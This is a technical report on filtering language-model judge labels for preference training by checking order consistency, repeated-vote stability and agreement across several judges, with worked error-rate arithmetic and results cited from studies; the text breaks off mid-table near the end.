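# Filtering model-judge labels by agreement before training on them

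## What judge labels are and why some are discarded before training

A judge is a language model that grades the output of other language models. A developer gives it a prompt, one or more responses and an instruction to evaluate them, and it returns a score, a ranking or a choice. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *From Generation to Judgment*, write this as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes n candidates and returns a result R. Comparisons of two candidates matter most for training data because several common training methods require pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Human annotators can make the same comparisons, but their work is expensive and slow, and Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) add in *Self-Taught Evaluators* that it goes out of date as the models being compared improve.

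Judges make mistakes, and a model trained on their labels can learn those mistakes. Many developers therefore test the labels first and discard those that fail. In the tests covered here, the developer gets the verdict more than once, changing something that should not affect it, and keeps the label only if the verdicts agree.

In this report, a pair is a prompt with two candidate responses. A referee is a judge model that labels pairs, usually one of several that label the same pair independently. A verdict is a referee's answer on a pair (first response, second response or tie), and a vote is a single sampled verdict. Filtering is meant to lower the label error rate, which is the share of labels that differ from a reference answer, usually a human one.

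### From a pair to a training example

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a short example. The prompt is "Compute 1+...+100". The first response shown to the referee is the bare answer, 5050, and the second includes the working, (1+100)100/2 = 5050. The referee's verdict is "second response", followed by reasons. These might be that both answers are correct, but the working lets a reader check the result.

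This is enough for one training example for a new judge. In the format Wang and colleagues use, the input is the evaluation instruction, the prompt and the two responses in a given order. The target is the referee's reasoning followed by its verdict. The training loss covers only the target, so the new judge learns to write evaluations, not the responses themselves.

Now the same judge gets the same pair with the worked answer first. In the illustration it again returns "second response", which this time means the bare 5050. The two verdicts contradict each other, so at most one can be right. A developer who had run the judge only once would have a well-formed example with plausible reasons attached, and no sign that the verdict depended on the order of the answers.

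### What the labels train

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains a model to reproduce the referee's text. If x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ the responses and j the reasoning plus verdict, training minimises −log π(j | x, y₁, y₂), where π is the probability that the model assigns to that text. Li and colleagues describe this as the most widely used way to train a judge. The loss treats every target alike, so the model is also trained to imitate mistaken verdicts and the reasoning that leads to them. Wang and colleagues could check verdicts directly because they had built each pair to include a response known to be worse, which was a good answer to a slightly altered version of the instruction. They sampled 15 judgments per pair, kept one whose verdict matched the known answer, and discarded the pair if none did. Most pairs come without a known answer, so developers have to use agreement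 as a proxy for correctness.

Preference training uses only the winner, so the label marks one response as chosen, y⁺, and the other as rejected, y⁻. A reward model learns from many such pairs to assign each response a number r(x, y), typically by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ is the logistic function. The developer then trains an assistant to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant without a separate reward model. It raises the assistant's probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. Under either method, a wrong label swaps y⁺ and y⁻, which is worse than wasting the example because it trains the model in the wrong direction.

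According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the developers of Olmo 3, an open language model from 2025, had GPT-4.1 choose winners and losers among the outputs of 23 open models, which gave them 125,000 pairs for DPO. Judges can also learn from preferences. In *Judging the Justification* (2026), Sun, Bai and colleagues first fine-tune a judge on good judgments and then apply DPO to pairs of judgments. In each pair, either only the chosen judgment reaches the right verdict, or both do and the chosen one has better reasons.

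### Three sources of error

The fault in the example above is sensitivity to presentation order, meaning that the verdict depends on which response comes first. Some judges tend to favor the first response and others the second.

A judge can also return different verdicts on the same pair in the same order, because a language model samples its text at random. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, but some variation remains even at zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, observed changing verdicts from fixed model versions at temperature zero. The likely causes, which Ayyagari did not isolate, are in the servers. Rounding can differ when the hardware processes many requests in one batch, and in models that route each request through only some of their parts, the routing can depend on which other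 requests arrive at the same moment.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI judges to compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the votes differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The pairs were deliberately close, so pairs with an obvious winner would probably give a lower figure. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses between trials, so the figure may well combine order sensitivity with chance. To separate the two effects, a developer has to repeat the question with the order fixed before swapping it. Shi and colleagues did this to make sure that the reversals they saw after a swap came from the swap.

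Repeating a comparison or swapping the order of the responses does not expose a judge's consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers, a certain style, or text the judge itself wrote. The influential paper *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) listed verbosity bias and self-enhancement bias alongside position bias, and *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) extends self-enhancement bias to responses from other models in the judge's family. These checks can also miss errors caused by lack of ability, since a judge that is unable to check a proof may misjudge it the same way every time.

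A simple model shows why these errors need different treatment. Let m be the margin by which a referee favours response A over response B on one showing:

m = q + p·o + b + e

Here q is the true difference in quality, o is +1 when A comes first and −1 when B does, and p is the strength of the judge's preference for the first position. The judge's stable bias on this pair is b, and e is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². If the developer averages k independent votes in one order, the noise variance falls to σ²/k, but p·o and b don't change. Averaging over both orders cancels p·o, because it enters once with each sign, but leaves b unchanged. Adding other judges replaces b with the average of all the judges' biases, which is small if those biases point in different directions but not if the judges share the same error.

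In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) derive a similar split for benchmark scores. In their formula, the noise terms shrink as the evaluation adds test scenarios and responses. The term for differences between judges shrinks only as more of the panel's judges take part, and it vanishes when all of them do. The formula measures error from the panel's average, so a bias shared by the whole panel doesn't count as error.

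When a judge gives verdicts instead of margins, averaging becomes majority voting, which can make the labels less accurate. Suppose a judge picks the better response on some pair with probability 0.7, independently on each vote. A majority of 5 votes is then right 84% of the time, and a majority of 11 votes is right 92% of the time. If a consistent bias lowers the probability to 0.3 on another pair, a majority of 11 votes is wrong 92% of the time. Adding votes makes the majority more likely to match the judge's usual answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Average accuracy over all pairs hides this, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models the probability of a correct vote with a beta distribution instead of a single number.

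Random mistakes in judge labels can favour either answer in a pair, so across many pairs they partly cancel out and mostly slow learning. A bias towards long answers shifts every label it affects in favour of the longer answer, and the trained model may learn length as if it were quality.

### The three checks and their names

Order consistency means that a referee picks the same response when the order of the two is swapped. This check is meant to catch labels that depend on presentation order. Judgment consistency means that when one referee votes repeatedly on the same pair in the same order, all the votes agree, or more than a set share of them do. This check is for random variation. Output consistency means that different referees give the same verdict on the same pair. This check is for individual referees' stable biases, but it cannot catch an error that all the referees share.

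None of the checks can replace another. For example, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge which always picks the first response agrees with itself perfectly on every repeat but has the largest possible position bias.

Papers use different names for these checks. Shi and colleagues call the swap test "position consistency" and repeated votes "repetition stability". The swap test is called "swap consistency" in *EmoPrefer* (2025) and "consistency" in the 2023 paper on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues report its complement, the "position flip rate". Repeated votes are also called "test-retest reliability", "within-judge stability" and, in *Rating Roulette* (2025), "intra-rater reliability". Agreement between referees is called "inter-judge agreement" in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, and "cross-judge agreement" in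 Yagubyan's paper.

Two terms with similar names mean something else. The "consistency rate" in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how often a judge's separate scores for two answers agree with its choice when it compares them directly. "Position-consistent accuracy", which Sun and colleagues report, counts the pairs a judge gets right in both orders, so developers can't filter with it unless they have reference answers.

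Most of these terms also refer to a statistic over a whole dataset, which is useful for comparing judges, but a filter has to decide on each pair separately. Turning the statistic into a filter is usually easy. For example, repetition stability is the share of votes that went to the most frequent verdict on each pair, averaged over all pairs. A filter skips the averaging and keeps a pair if its own share reaches a threshold, such as four votes out of five.

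### What to do with a doubtful label

The simplest response to a failed check is to drop the pair. *Rehearse* (2026) applies this rule to evaluation under the name "strict consensus", which means that the judge abstains if its verdicts in the two orders disagree. Each added requirement lowers retention, the share of pairs that a filter keeps. The dropped pairs are unlikely to be a random sample, since close comparisons are most likely to fail.

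Asking the judge again keeps more pairs but requires more calls. *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024) had each judge model vote three times in each answer order, took the majority within each order, and then compared the two majorities. Extra votes like these only resolve doubt caused by random variation. Swapping the order is more useful when the doubt comes from the order, and asking a different judge is more useful when it comes from the judge's bias.

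A human annotator can settle the label when more calls to a model would not. Human labeling is the most expensive option per pair, so it suits a small remainder of pairs, or subjects where a wrong label does unusual damage.

A developer can also keep the label and give it less weight, for example by multiplying the pair's training loss by the share of votes behind the verdict. *Language Model Council* (2024) applies the same idea to ranking models, keeping inconsistent votes and relying on later aggregation to reduce their influence. The paper notes that removing these votes automatically would have given the less consistent judges less weight, because fewer of their votes would have counted.

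An older convention, which Li and colleagues trace to the early work on judges, records a tie when the judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree. In ordinary DPO, this amounts to dropping the pair, since a tie has no chosen response. When a new judge is trained by supervised fine-tuning, the tie becomes a target, and the new judge learns that the two responses are equally good, although the developer knows only that one judge could not tell them apart.

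## Checking one referee: swapped order and repeated votes

Checking order consistency and judgment consistency takes only one referee. Swapping the order of each pair tests order consistency. It takes one extra call per pair and catches many of the problems with single verdicts. But a verdict can change after a swap because of the order or by chance, and repeated votes are needed to separate the two.

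### Running the swap check

The developer calls the referee twice with the same instruction and settings, showing response y₁ and then y₂ in the first call, and y₂ and then y₁ in the second. The second call uses a fresh context so that the referee has no access to its earlier verdict. Any material that belongs to a response has to move with it. For example, *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) compares programs using screenshots and error messages, and swaps these along with the code.

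A verdict names a position, so the developer has to translate the second verdict back before comparing it with the first. Let π be the operator that turns "first response" into "second response" and the reverse, and leaves a tie unchanged. If v₁₂ is the verdict in the original order and v₂₁ the verdict after the swap, the developer keeps the pair when

v₁₂ = π(v₂₁) and v₁₂ ≠ tie

and drops it otherwise. The first condition is the one in *CriterAlign*. The second is there because preference training needs a winner. In the arithmetic example of the previous section, the referee answered "second response" in both orders. Applying π to the second verdict gives "first response", which does not match, so the pair goes.

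Ties need their own rule. A judge that can pick either response or declare a tie has nine possible pairs of verdicts across the two orders. In two of them it picks the same response both times, in two it picks different responses, which is a flip, and in one it declares a tie both times. The other four are half-ties, with a winner in one order and a tie in the other. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, treats half-ties as errors, because a stable judge should preserve a tie after the swap. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), which builds preference data for ranking products in online shops, counts a judge as committed only if it picks the same product in both orders, and treats a flip as an abstention, the same as a declared tie.

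Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, use numbers instead. They score a response 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, then average its scores over the two orders. A half-tie averages 0.75 or 0.25, while a flip and a double tie both average 0.5. This is convenient for ranking models, but a filter may need to distinguish flips from double ties. A double tie is a stable verdict, so unlike a flip, it can serve as a target for a new judge trained by supervised fine-tuning. Half-ties fall in between, since the referee never preferred the other response. The safe default is to drop them, but a developer who is short of data can check a sample against human labels before including them.

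Some judges answer on a graded scale. *Language Model Council* used four grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no tie. It counted a pair as consistent whenever both verdicts favored the same response, however strongly. This is sensible for a filter, since the training label usually records only the winner.

The developer also has to decide what to do with outputs that contain no readable verdict. Each comparison needs a readable verdict in both orders, so a failure in either one makes it unusable. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) could use only 1,831 of 2,400 comparisons from one of their judges, Llama-3.1-8B, because the rest did not follow the required format in both orders. Discarding such pairs applies a second filter, which favors pairs on which the judge follows the format more easily. It is better to retry the failed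 call first.

### What the swap keeps

Suppose a referee picks the better response 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. With the order chosen at random, a single verdict is right 75% of the time. Suppose also that the two verdicts on a pair are independent and that there are no ties. Out of 1,000 pairs, the swap check gives these results:

| | Right when the better response is second | Wrong when the better response is second |
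|---|---|---|
| **Right when the better response is first** | 540 kept, label right | 360 dropped, first position chosen twice |
| **Wrong when the better response is first** | 60 dropped, second position chosen twice | 40 kept, label wrong |

The check keeps 580 pairs (58%), and 540 of those labels (93%) are right. The number of wrong labels falls from 250 to 40.

The price is that the 420 dropped pairs include many on which a single verdict would have been right. On a flipped pair, one of the two verdicts is right and the other is wrong, so a developer who had made only one call, in a random order, would have had the right label half the time. The filter therefore throws away 210 right labels to get rid of 210 wrong ones. This holds for any referee, provided that each pair has a better response and the referee returns no ties. If F is the share of pairs that flip and A is the accuracy of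 the labels that survive, the accuracy of a single verdict is (1 − F)·A + F/2, and the gain from filtering is

A − [(1 − F)·A + F/2] = F·(A − ½)

In the example, 0.42 × (0.931 − 0.5) gives the gain of 18 percentage points. The formula does not require the two verdicts to be independent. Since A cannot exceed 1, the swap check can raise accuracy by at most half the flip rate.

The 93% does depend on the referee's errors in the two orders being independent, which is a generous assumption. A referee with the same two accuracies might instead give fixed verdicts and get the same hard pairs wrong in either order. If it gets a pair right in the easier position whenever it gets it right in the harder one, it is right twice on 60% of pairs and wrong twice on 10%. The check then keeps 70% of pairs, and only 86% of their labels are right.

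Real judges can do much worse. Shaik and colleagues ran four small open models, three from the Qwen3 series and Llama-3.1-8B, on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons with reference answers. The models flipped on 31.5% to 50.4% of pairs. Their verdicts in the original order were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where they did not flip, compared with 47% to 51% of the pairs where they did. By the formula above, the gain from filtering is between 3 and 10 points, depending on the judge. Flips were a sign of unreliable labels, but at least three in ten of the labels that passed the filter were still wrong.

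### Telling order effects from chance

A flip can happen by chance, so it does not prove that the order caused it. A second referee with no order bias might pick the better response 75% of the time in either position, independently on each call. It would be right once and wrong once with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, so it would flip on 37.5% of pairs. That is close to the first referee's 42%, even though the first referee's accuracy differs by 30 points between positions. The swap check would keep the other 62.5% of the second referee's pairs, and 90% of those labels would be right.

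The two cases fit one formula. If p is a referee's average accuracy over the two positions and d is the distance of each position's accuracy from that average, the flip rate is

F = 2p(1 − p) + 2d²

The first referee has p = 0.75 and d = 0.15, so its order bias raises the flip rate by only 4.5 points, from 37.5% to 42%.

Awuni and colleagues use the two ends of this range as a test. Chance alone gives a flip rate of 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first response with probability q flips at a rate of q² + (1 − q)², which is above 50% unless q is one half. A flip rate over 50% therefore points to an order effect. They had four open-weight judges, released in 2024, compare responses to 194 prompts. Gemma 2 flipped on 78.8% of pairs and Yi 1.5 on 53.4%. If these two judges followed position alone, they would have picked the first response about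 88% and 63% of the time. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 flipped on 47.3% and 42.1%, so their flip rates cannot distinguish chance from a milder order bias. The same is true of most judges a developer would consider today.

The direction of the flips gives some indication of whether the referee favours one position. In the first worked example, the referee chose the first position both times in 360 of the 420 flipped pairs, whereas an unbiased referee would split its flips evenly. But an even split does not rule out order effects, because a referee may lean towards the first position on some questions and the second on others. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tests a model called JEV on political science replications and reports almost equal flip rates in two studies, 8.8% and 8.5%. The model leaned towards the second statement in one study and had almost no overall lean in the other.

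Repeating the question in the same order settles the matter. Suppose a referee picks a given response with probability a when it comes first and b when it comes second. Two votes in the same order disagree with probability 2a(1 − a) or 2b(1 − b), depending on the order. Two votes in opposite orders disagree about the response with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Subtracting the average of the same-order rates from the swap rate leaves

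(a − b)²

which is zero when order has no effect. For the first referee, the swap rate is 42% and the average same-order rate is 33%, and the difference of 9 points is the square of the 30-point gap. For the second referee both rates are 37.5% and the difference is zero. Over a whole dataset, the difference equals the average of (a − b)² across pairs, so order effects in opposite directions do not cancel. Two votes in each order, on a few hundred pairs, are enough for a usable estimate.

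Several studies have compared swapping the order of the answers with repeating the same request, and in most of them order matters more than chance. Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 pairs in the same order and saw no verdict change, whereas swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, so there was little room for chance. In *JEV versus LLMs*, replaying 493 identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, so chance explains only a small part of the 8.5% to 8.8% of verdicts that flipped when the order was swapped. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, each judge voted three times per order. Votes within an order were inconsistent in about 4% of cases, while the majority verdict changed between orders in 17%, even though the judges had been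 instructed to avoid positional bias.

For the same reason, repeated votes in one order are no substitute for a swap. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, had Gemini 3 Pro compare human and AI edits three times in each order. Runs in the same order agreed 83% to 87% of the time, but the AI editors' win rates shifted sharply with the order. To compare the judge with human viewers, the benchmark then used the majority of three votes with the human edit always first, which keeps the position bias in full.

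### How often current judges flip

Flip rates have fallen since 2024, but not to zero. The 20 judges in *Language Model Council* were consistent on only 49.2% of pairs on average, with a range from 23.5% to 74.6%. They compared replies to emotional dilemmas, where the better answer is often a matter of taste.

The best recent figures come from *CodeHOI* (Park, Chang and Park, 2026), which uses frontier models to write animations of hands handling objects. Four models each produced a result for the same 20 tasks, giving six pairs per task and 120 in all. The same four models then judged every pair in both orders. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its preference on 24 pairs (20.0%), Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 20 (16.7%), GPT-6.1 Sol on 19 (15.8%) and GPT-6 Astra on 14 (11.7%). These counts are small, so the ranking of the four judges is not firm. The judges also did not repeat any pair in the same order, so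 some of the flips may be due to chance. *CodeHOI* counts a flipped pair as a tie worth half a win to each side. Anyone using these judges to filter labels would drop the pair instead, and by the limit above would gain at most 6 to 10 points of accuracy.

| Study | Judges | Material | Disagreement after a swap | Disagreement in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Model Council* | 20 models of 2024 | Emotional dilemmas | 25–77%, mean 51% | – |
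| Awuni and colleagues | Four open models of 2024 | General prompts | 42–79% | – |
| Shaik and colleagues | Four small open models | JudgeBench | 32–50% | 0 of 100 pairs |
| Shaik and colleagues | The same four | MT-Bench | 17–38% | – |
| *LLMAdBench* | Eight models | Answers with advertising | Mean 31%, lowest 24% | – |
| Park and colleagues | Four frontier models of 2026 | Animations | 12–20% | – |
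| *JEV versus LLMs* | JEV | Political statements | 8.5–8.8% | 1.4% |

The rows differ in material as much as in model, so they don't rank the judges. The same four judges in the study by Shaik and colleagues flipped far less on MT-Bench than on JudgeBench. *LLMAdBench* also counts broken ties as errors, which raises its figure. A developer should measure the flip rate on the pairs that need labels, because a published rate for the same judge on other material can be off by a factor of two.

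### Repeated votes and thresholds

To check judgment consistency, the developer fixes the order of the two responses, collects k votes and counts how many went to each response. The filter keeps the pair if the larger count is at least a set share τ of the k votes. Yagubyan instead measures the share of votes that differ from the most frequent verdict, so τ = 0.8 allows up to 20% of votes to differ. To check order as well, the developer collects k votes in each order and keeps the pair only if the same response reaches the threshold in both.

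The choice of threshold makes a large difference. For a pair on which each vote is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Calls | Share of pairs kept | Share of kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 1 | 100% | 70% |
| Majority of five | 5 | 100% | 84% |
| Three of three | 3 | 37% | 92.7% |
| Four of five | 5 | 56% | 94.5% |
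| Five of five | 5 | 17% | 98.6% |

Requiring all five votes to agree, instead of four of five, cuts the error rate among the kept labels from 5.5% to 1.4%, but it also removes more than two thirds of the pairs that four of five keeps. Four of five is the better rule here unless pairs are very easy to get. It also has a lower error rate than three of three and keeps more pairs, though it takes two more calls.

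The reason lies in how votes carry evidence. If each vote is right with probability p, the odds that the majority is right are

(p / (1 − p))^m

where m is the lead, the number of votes for the majority minus the number against it. A 5–0 result has a lead of five and is right 98.6% of the time. A 4–1 result has a lead of three and is right 92.7% of the time, exactly like a 3–0 result. A 3–2 result has a lead of one and is right 70% of the time, which is no better than a single vote, although the developer has paid for five. On these pairs 3–2 results make up 44% of the total, and dropping them is what raises accuracy from 84% to 94.5%.

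Votes in each order also show why a pair failed the swap check. If a response gets all five votes when it comes first and none when it comes second, that indicates an order effect, whereas a change from 3–2 to 2–3 indicates a close call. Five votes per order distinguish the two fairly reliably, since a referee with no order bias that is right 75% of the time would produce opposite majorities of at least four to one on only 2% of pairs.

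Extra votes can even raise retention. The referee in the first worked example is right 90% of the time in the easier position and 60% in the harder one. With three votes in each position, its majority is right 97% and 65% of the time. Requiring the two majorities to agree keeps 64% of pairs, and 98% of those labels are right, compared with 58% and 93% for one vote in each order. The improvement depends on the referee being right more than half the time in both positions. If its accuracy in the harder position were 40%, more votes would make its majority there wrong more often, and the check would drop the pair more often, as it should when order decides the verdict.

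### How many votes a stable majority needs

Yagubyan tested how quickly a majority settles. The two judges averaged 13.6% minority votes across 29 pairs, but few pairs were close to that average. Votes were nearly unanimous on about half of the pairs, with 2.9% in the minority. The minority share averaged 23.6% on the other half, and each judge had eight pairs above 20%. One pair reached 56%, which is possible only because a tie counts as a third verdict. Votes were least stable on coding, writing and reasoning tasks, and most stable on factual questions and role-play.

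Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 votes and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single vote matched 86.6% of the time. It took about 3 votes to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. For the stable half of the pairs, 3 votes were enough to reach 95%, but the unstable half needed 15 to reach 90% and did not reach 95% even with 50.

These figures are a guide to how many votes to collect, with two reservations. First, the reference is the judge's own verdict after 50 votes, so the curve measures how soon the votes settle on that verdict, and a judge that is reliably wrong would score perfectly. Second, filtering labels can take fewer votes than ranking models. Ranking requires a verdict on every pair, which may take 15 votes for the hard ones, but a filter can drop a pair as soon as its votes split, because a pair that needs 50 votes probably has no clear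 winner to learn from. Three to five votes per order are usually enough for filtering.

Lowering the temperature makes repeated votes more consistent, but it also hides the disagreement a filter needs to identify close pairs. At temperature zero, the share of minority votes in Yagubyan's study fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A referee that would split 55 to 45 at the default temperature may return the same verdict every time at zero, and the filter then treats the pair as easy. Developers who want to use judgment consistency should sample the votes at a temperature above zero and reserve temperature zero for the plain swap check, where it makes a flip easier to interpret.

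Neither check varies the wording of the instruction. When Yagubyan reworded it without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. A developer could vary the wording between votes as well as the order.

### Where the usual answer is wrong

More votes also reinforce a referee's usual answer when that answer is wrong, and a stricter threshold does not help. The four-of-five rule keeps 56% of pairs whether each vote is right with probability 0.7 or 0.3, but at 0.3, 94.5% of the kept labels are wrong. The filter cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart because it measures only agreement, and votes agree equally often on both.

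*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows this split. Its judges answer yes or no to whether a research report or a coding session meets one written requirement, and human annotators supplied the reference answers. On the 80.2% of requirements where a single call was usually right, voting pushed accuracy towards 100%. On the other 19.8%, where a single call was usually wrong, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. The judges assess one requirement at a time rather than compare two responses, but the arithmetic of voting is the same.

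The 10.5% figure matters for the choice of threshold because it means that where these judges were wrong, they were wrong nearly every time. Such errors are more stable than many right answers, so a strict threshold tends to keep them. Suppose that a referee is right with probability 0.7 on 90% of pairs and with probability 0.1 on the remaining 10%. A majority of five votes gives the right label on 75% of all pairs. Requiring four of five to agree keeps 60% of pairs and raises accuracy to 80%. Requiring all five to agree keeps only 21%, and accuracy drops to 71%, lower than with a simple majority, because the pairs that the referee usually gets wrong now make up more than a quarter of those kept.

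The swap check concentrates stable biases in a similar way. Awuni and colleagues measured whether judges favor responses from models of their own family. Over all pairs, counting verdicts that flipped when the order was swapped as half a win for each side, responses got 6.7 points more support from judges of their own family than from judges of other families. On the pairs where the verdict survived the swap, the difference was 21.1 points. They warn against reading the second number as a corrected estimate, since the selection changes which pairs and which judges are in the sample. Qwen, for instance, contributes many more stable pairs than Gemma. But a developer who trains on order-consistent labels makes that same selection. Position bias had been diluting the family preference, and the filter removes that dilution. Finding these errors requires judges from other families or human labels.

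### Strict consensus when the judge lacks information

*Rehearse* tests the swap check against measured outcomes instead of human opinion, which is rare. Its judges predict which of two proposed changes to a machine-learning program will improve the program's results, and the experiments had already been run, so the right answer is known. On 296 pairs with one successful and one unsuccessful change, three judge models returned the same verdict in both orders about 82% of the time, and 79.5% of those verdicts were right. By the formula for flipped pairs, single verdicts would have been right about 74% of the time, so the check raised accuracy by about 5 points but left out 18% of the pairs. It also reduced the spread between runs from 5.1 points to 1.7, because it left out most of the pairs whose verdicts were most likely to change from one run to the next.

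The same study gives the clearest warning against treating retention as a sign of quality. The changes came from automated research runs, in which an agent keeps each modification that helps and builds on it. Early in a run, the judges gave a consistent verdict on 76% of pairs and were right on 82.8% of those. Once three or more changes had succeeded, they gave a consistent verdict on 85% of pairs but were right on only 56.9% of those. A developer who tracked only the flip rate would have concluded that the labels were improving. At that stage the check added about one point of accuracy, because very little of the error was related to order.

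The judges erred because they lacked information about what the agent had already tried. When *Rehearse* added short records of similar earlier attempts and their outcomes, accuracy on the late pairs rose to 83.5%, and the share of consistent verdicts fell from 85% to 77%. Most of this improvement came from better verdicts rather than more abstentions, since accuracy on the late pairs that both versions of the judge decided rose from 63.4% to 82.5%. When a sample with known answers shows many consistent errors, it is therefore worth checking the referee's input before making the filter stricter.

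### Dropping criteria instead of pairs

Discarding a whole pair because of one flip can be wasteful. A referee may consistently find that one program runs and the other crashes, and flip only on which looks nicer. *CriterAlign* therefore applies the swap check to each criterion. A model first lists criteria for the task. The judge then compares the two programs on each criterion and gives one of four verdicts: first response, second response, tie, or insufficient evidence. If a criterion ends in a tie, the method splits it into narrower ones and judges those. It then repeats every comparison in the swapped order and keeps only the criteria for which v₁₂ = π(v₂₁), including ties. A final model call uses the surviving criteria and their verdicts to choose a winner.

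The test used 3,785 pairs of programs with human preferences, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B was the judge. Adding the swap filter to the rest of the method raised accuracy from 63.6% to 64.6%. The complete method reached 66.3%, against 60.4% for the same model asked directly for a verdict. Most of the improvement came from other parts, especially guidance that a second model had distilled from the differences between human and judge preferences. One point is a small gain for swapping every criterion, but it is measured over all pairs, with none dropped, while the gains from the ordinary swap check apply only to the pairs that remain.

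Filtering by criterion suits material where pairs are scarce or expensive and where a judge can assess parts of quality one at a time, as with code. The number of calls grows with the number of criteria, so a pair with eight criteria needs at least seventeen calls, while the plain swap check needs two. The final label can still depend on which program comes first, because the last call presents them in only one order. A developer who wants to train on these labels should also run that call in both orders and drop the pair if the winner changes.

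## Checking across referees

Swapping the order of the responses and repeating the question don't catch errors that a referee makes every time, but a different model may not make those errors. The developer therefore has several referees label the same pair and keeps it only if enough of them pick the same response. This helps less when the referees are often wrong on the same pairs, and models from different developers make the same errors more often than one might expect.

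### Collecting and counting verdicts

As in the swap check, every call uses a fresh context. If a referee's context included another referee's verdict, the referee might copy it, and their agreement would then add no evidence.

Presentation order can also make referees agree for the wrong reason. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models compared 1,000 pairs of responses, and all nine leaned towards the response labeled A even though the prompt warned them against position bias. If every referee sees a pair in the same order, a shared bias like this pushes them all towards the same verdict. The developer can run the swap check within each referee before comparing their verdicts, or at least vary the order from one referee to the next.

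The developer then translates positions back into responses and counts the verdicts. A majority rule requires more than half of the referees to pick the same response, a supermajority rule requires a larger set share, such as four out of five, and unanimity requires all of them. A tie verdict counts for neither response, so one tie is enough to break unanimity. The developer needs to retry unreadable verdicts here too. If one of three verdicts is unreadable, accepting the other two as unanimous would loosen the rule for that pair.

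With three referees and no ties, at least two always agree on each pair, so a majority rule can correct labels but filters out no pairs.

### What each rule keeps

Take 10,000 pairs and three referees. On 70% of the pairs one response is clearly better, and each referee is right 95% of the time. The other 30% are close, and each referee is right 60% of the time. Within each group the referees err independently. A single referee would mislabel 15.5% of all pairs. With three, the verdicts fall out like this:

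| | Clear pairs | Close pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 6,002 | 648 | 6,650 |
| All three wrong | 1 | 192 | 193 |
| Split two to one | 997 | 2,160 | 3,157 |
| **Total** | **7,000** | **3,000** | **10,000** |

Requiring unanimity keeps 6,843 pairs (68%), of which 193 (2.8%) have wrong labels. Nearly all of those errors are on close pairs. The filter also reduces close pairs from 30% of the pool to 12% of what remains, so a judge trained on the result gets few examples of the hardest comparisons.

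More referees allow rules between majority and unanimity:

| Rule | Pairs kept | Label error rate | Close pairs among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One referee | 100% | 15.5% | 30% |
| Majority of three | 100% | 11.1% | 30% |
| Three of three | 68% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Majority of five | 100% | 9.6% | 30% |
| Four of five | 81% | 3.2% | 16% |
| Five of five | 57% | 0.5% | 5% |

Requiring four of five referees to agree is an attractive compromise. The error rate is close to that of three unanimous referees, and it keeps 13 more of every 100 pairs.

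Moving from majority to unanimity is worthwhile only if the majority does badly on the split pairs. The gain follows the formula for the swap check, with the majority's accuracy on split pairs, S, in place of one half. If D is the share of pairs that split and A the accuracy of the unanimous labels, the gain is

D × (A − S)

In the example, the majority is right on 71% of the split pairs, so the gain is 0.316 × (0.972 − 0.711), or about 8 percentage points. The filter discards about 2,240 correct labels to remove about 910 wrong ones.

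### Errors that every referee makes

The example assumed that only difficulty links the referees' errors. Suppose instead that all three make the same error on 5% of pairs, perhaps because they all mistake a confident tone for accuracy, and that the other 95% behave as before. A single referee then mislabels 19.7% of pairs, and requiring unanimity lowers the error rate only to 9.8%, rather than 2.8%.

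The filter keeps all 500 of these pairs while dropping about a third of the others, so they make up 7% of the filtered data and almost three quarters of its wrong labels. Retention rises from 68% to 70%. A developer who looked only at agreement would think the second set of labels was slightly better than the first.

The verdicts alone can't reveal an error that all the referees share. When three referees all choose the first response, their votes are the same whether that response is better or all three have been misled by the same flaw. A statistical model of the votes can't distinguish these cases either, because it uses only the votes. To find a shared error, the developer needs information from outside the panel, such as a human label, a known answer or the result of running the code.

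Adding referees does not help much either, and past a certain point it does harm:

| Referees, all of whom must agree | Error rate, no shared errors | Error rate, shared errors on 5% of pairs | Pairs kept, with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 19.7% | 100% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 9.8% | 70% |
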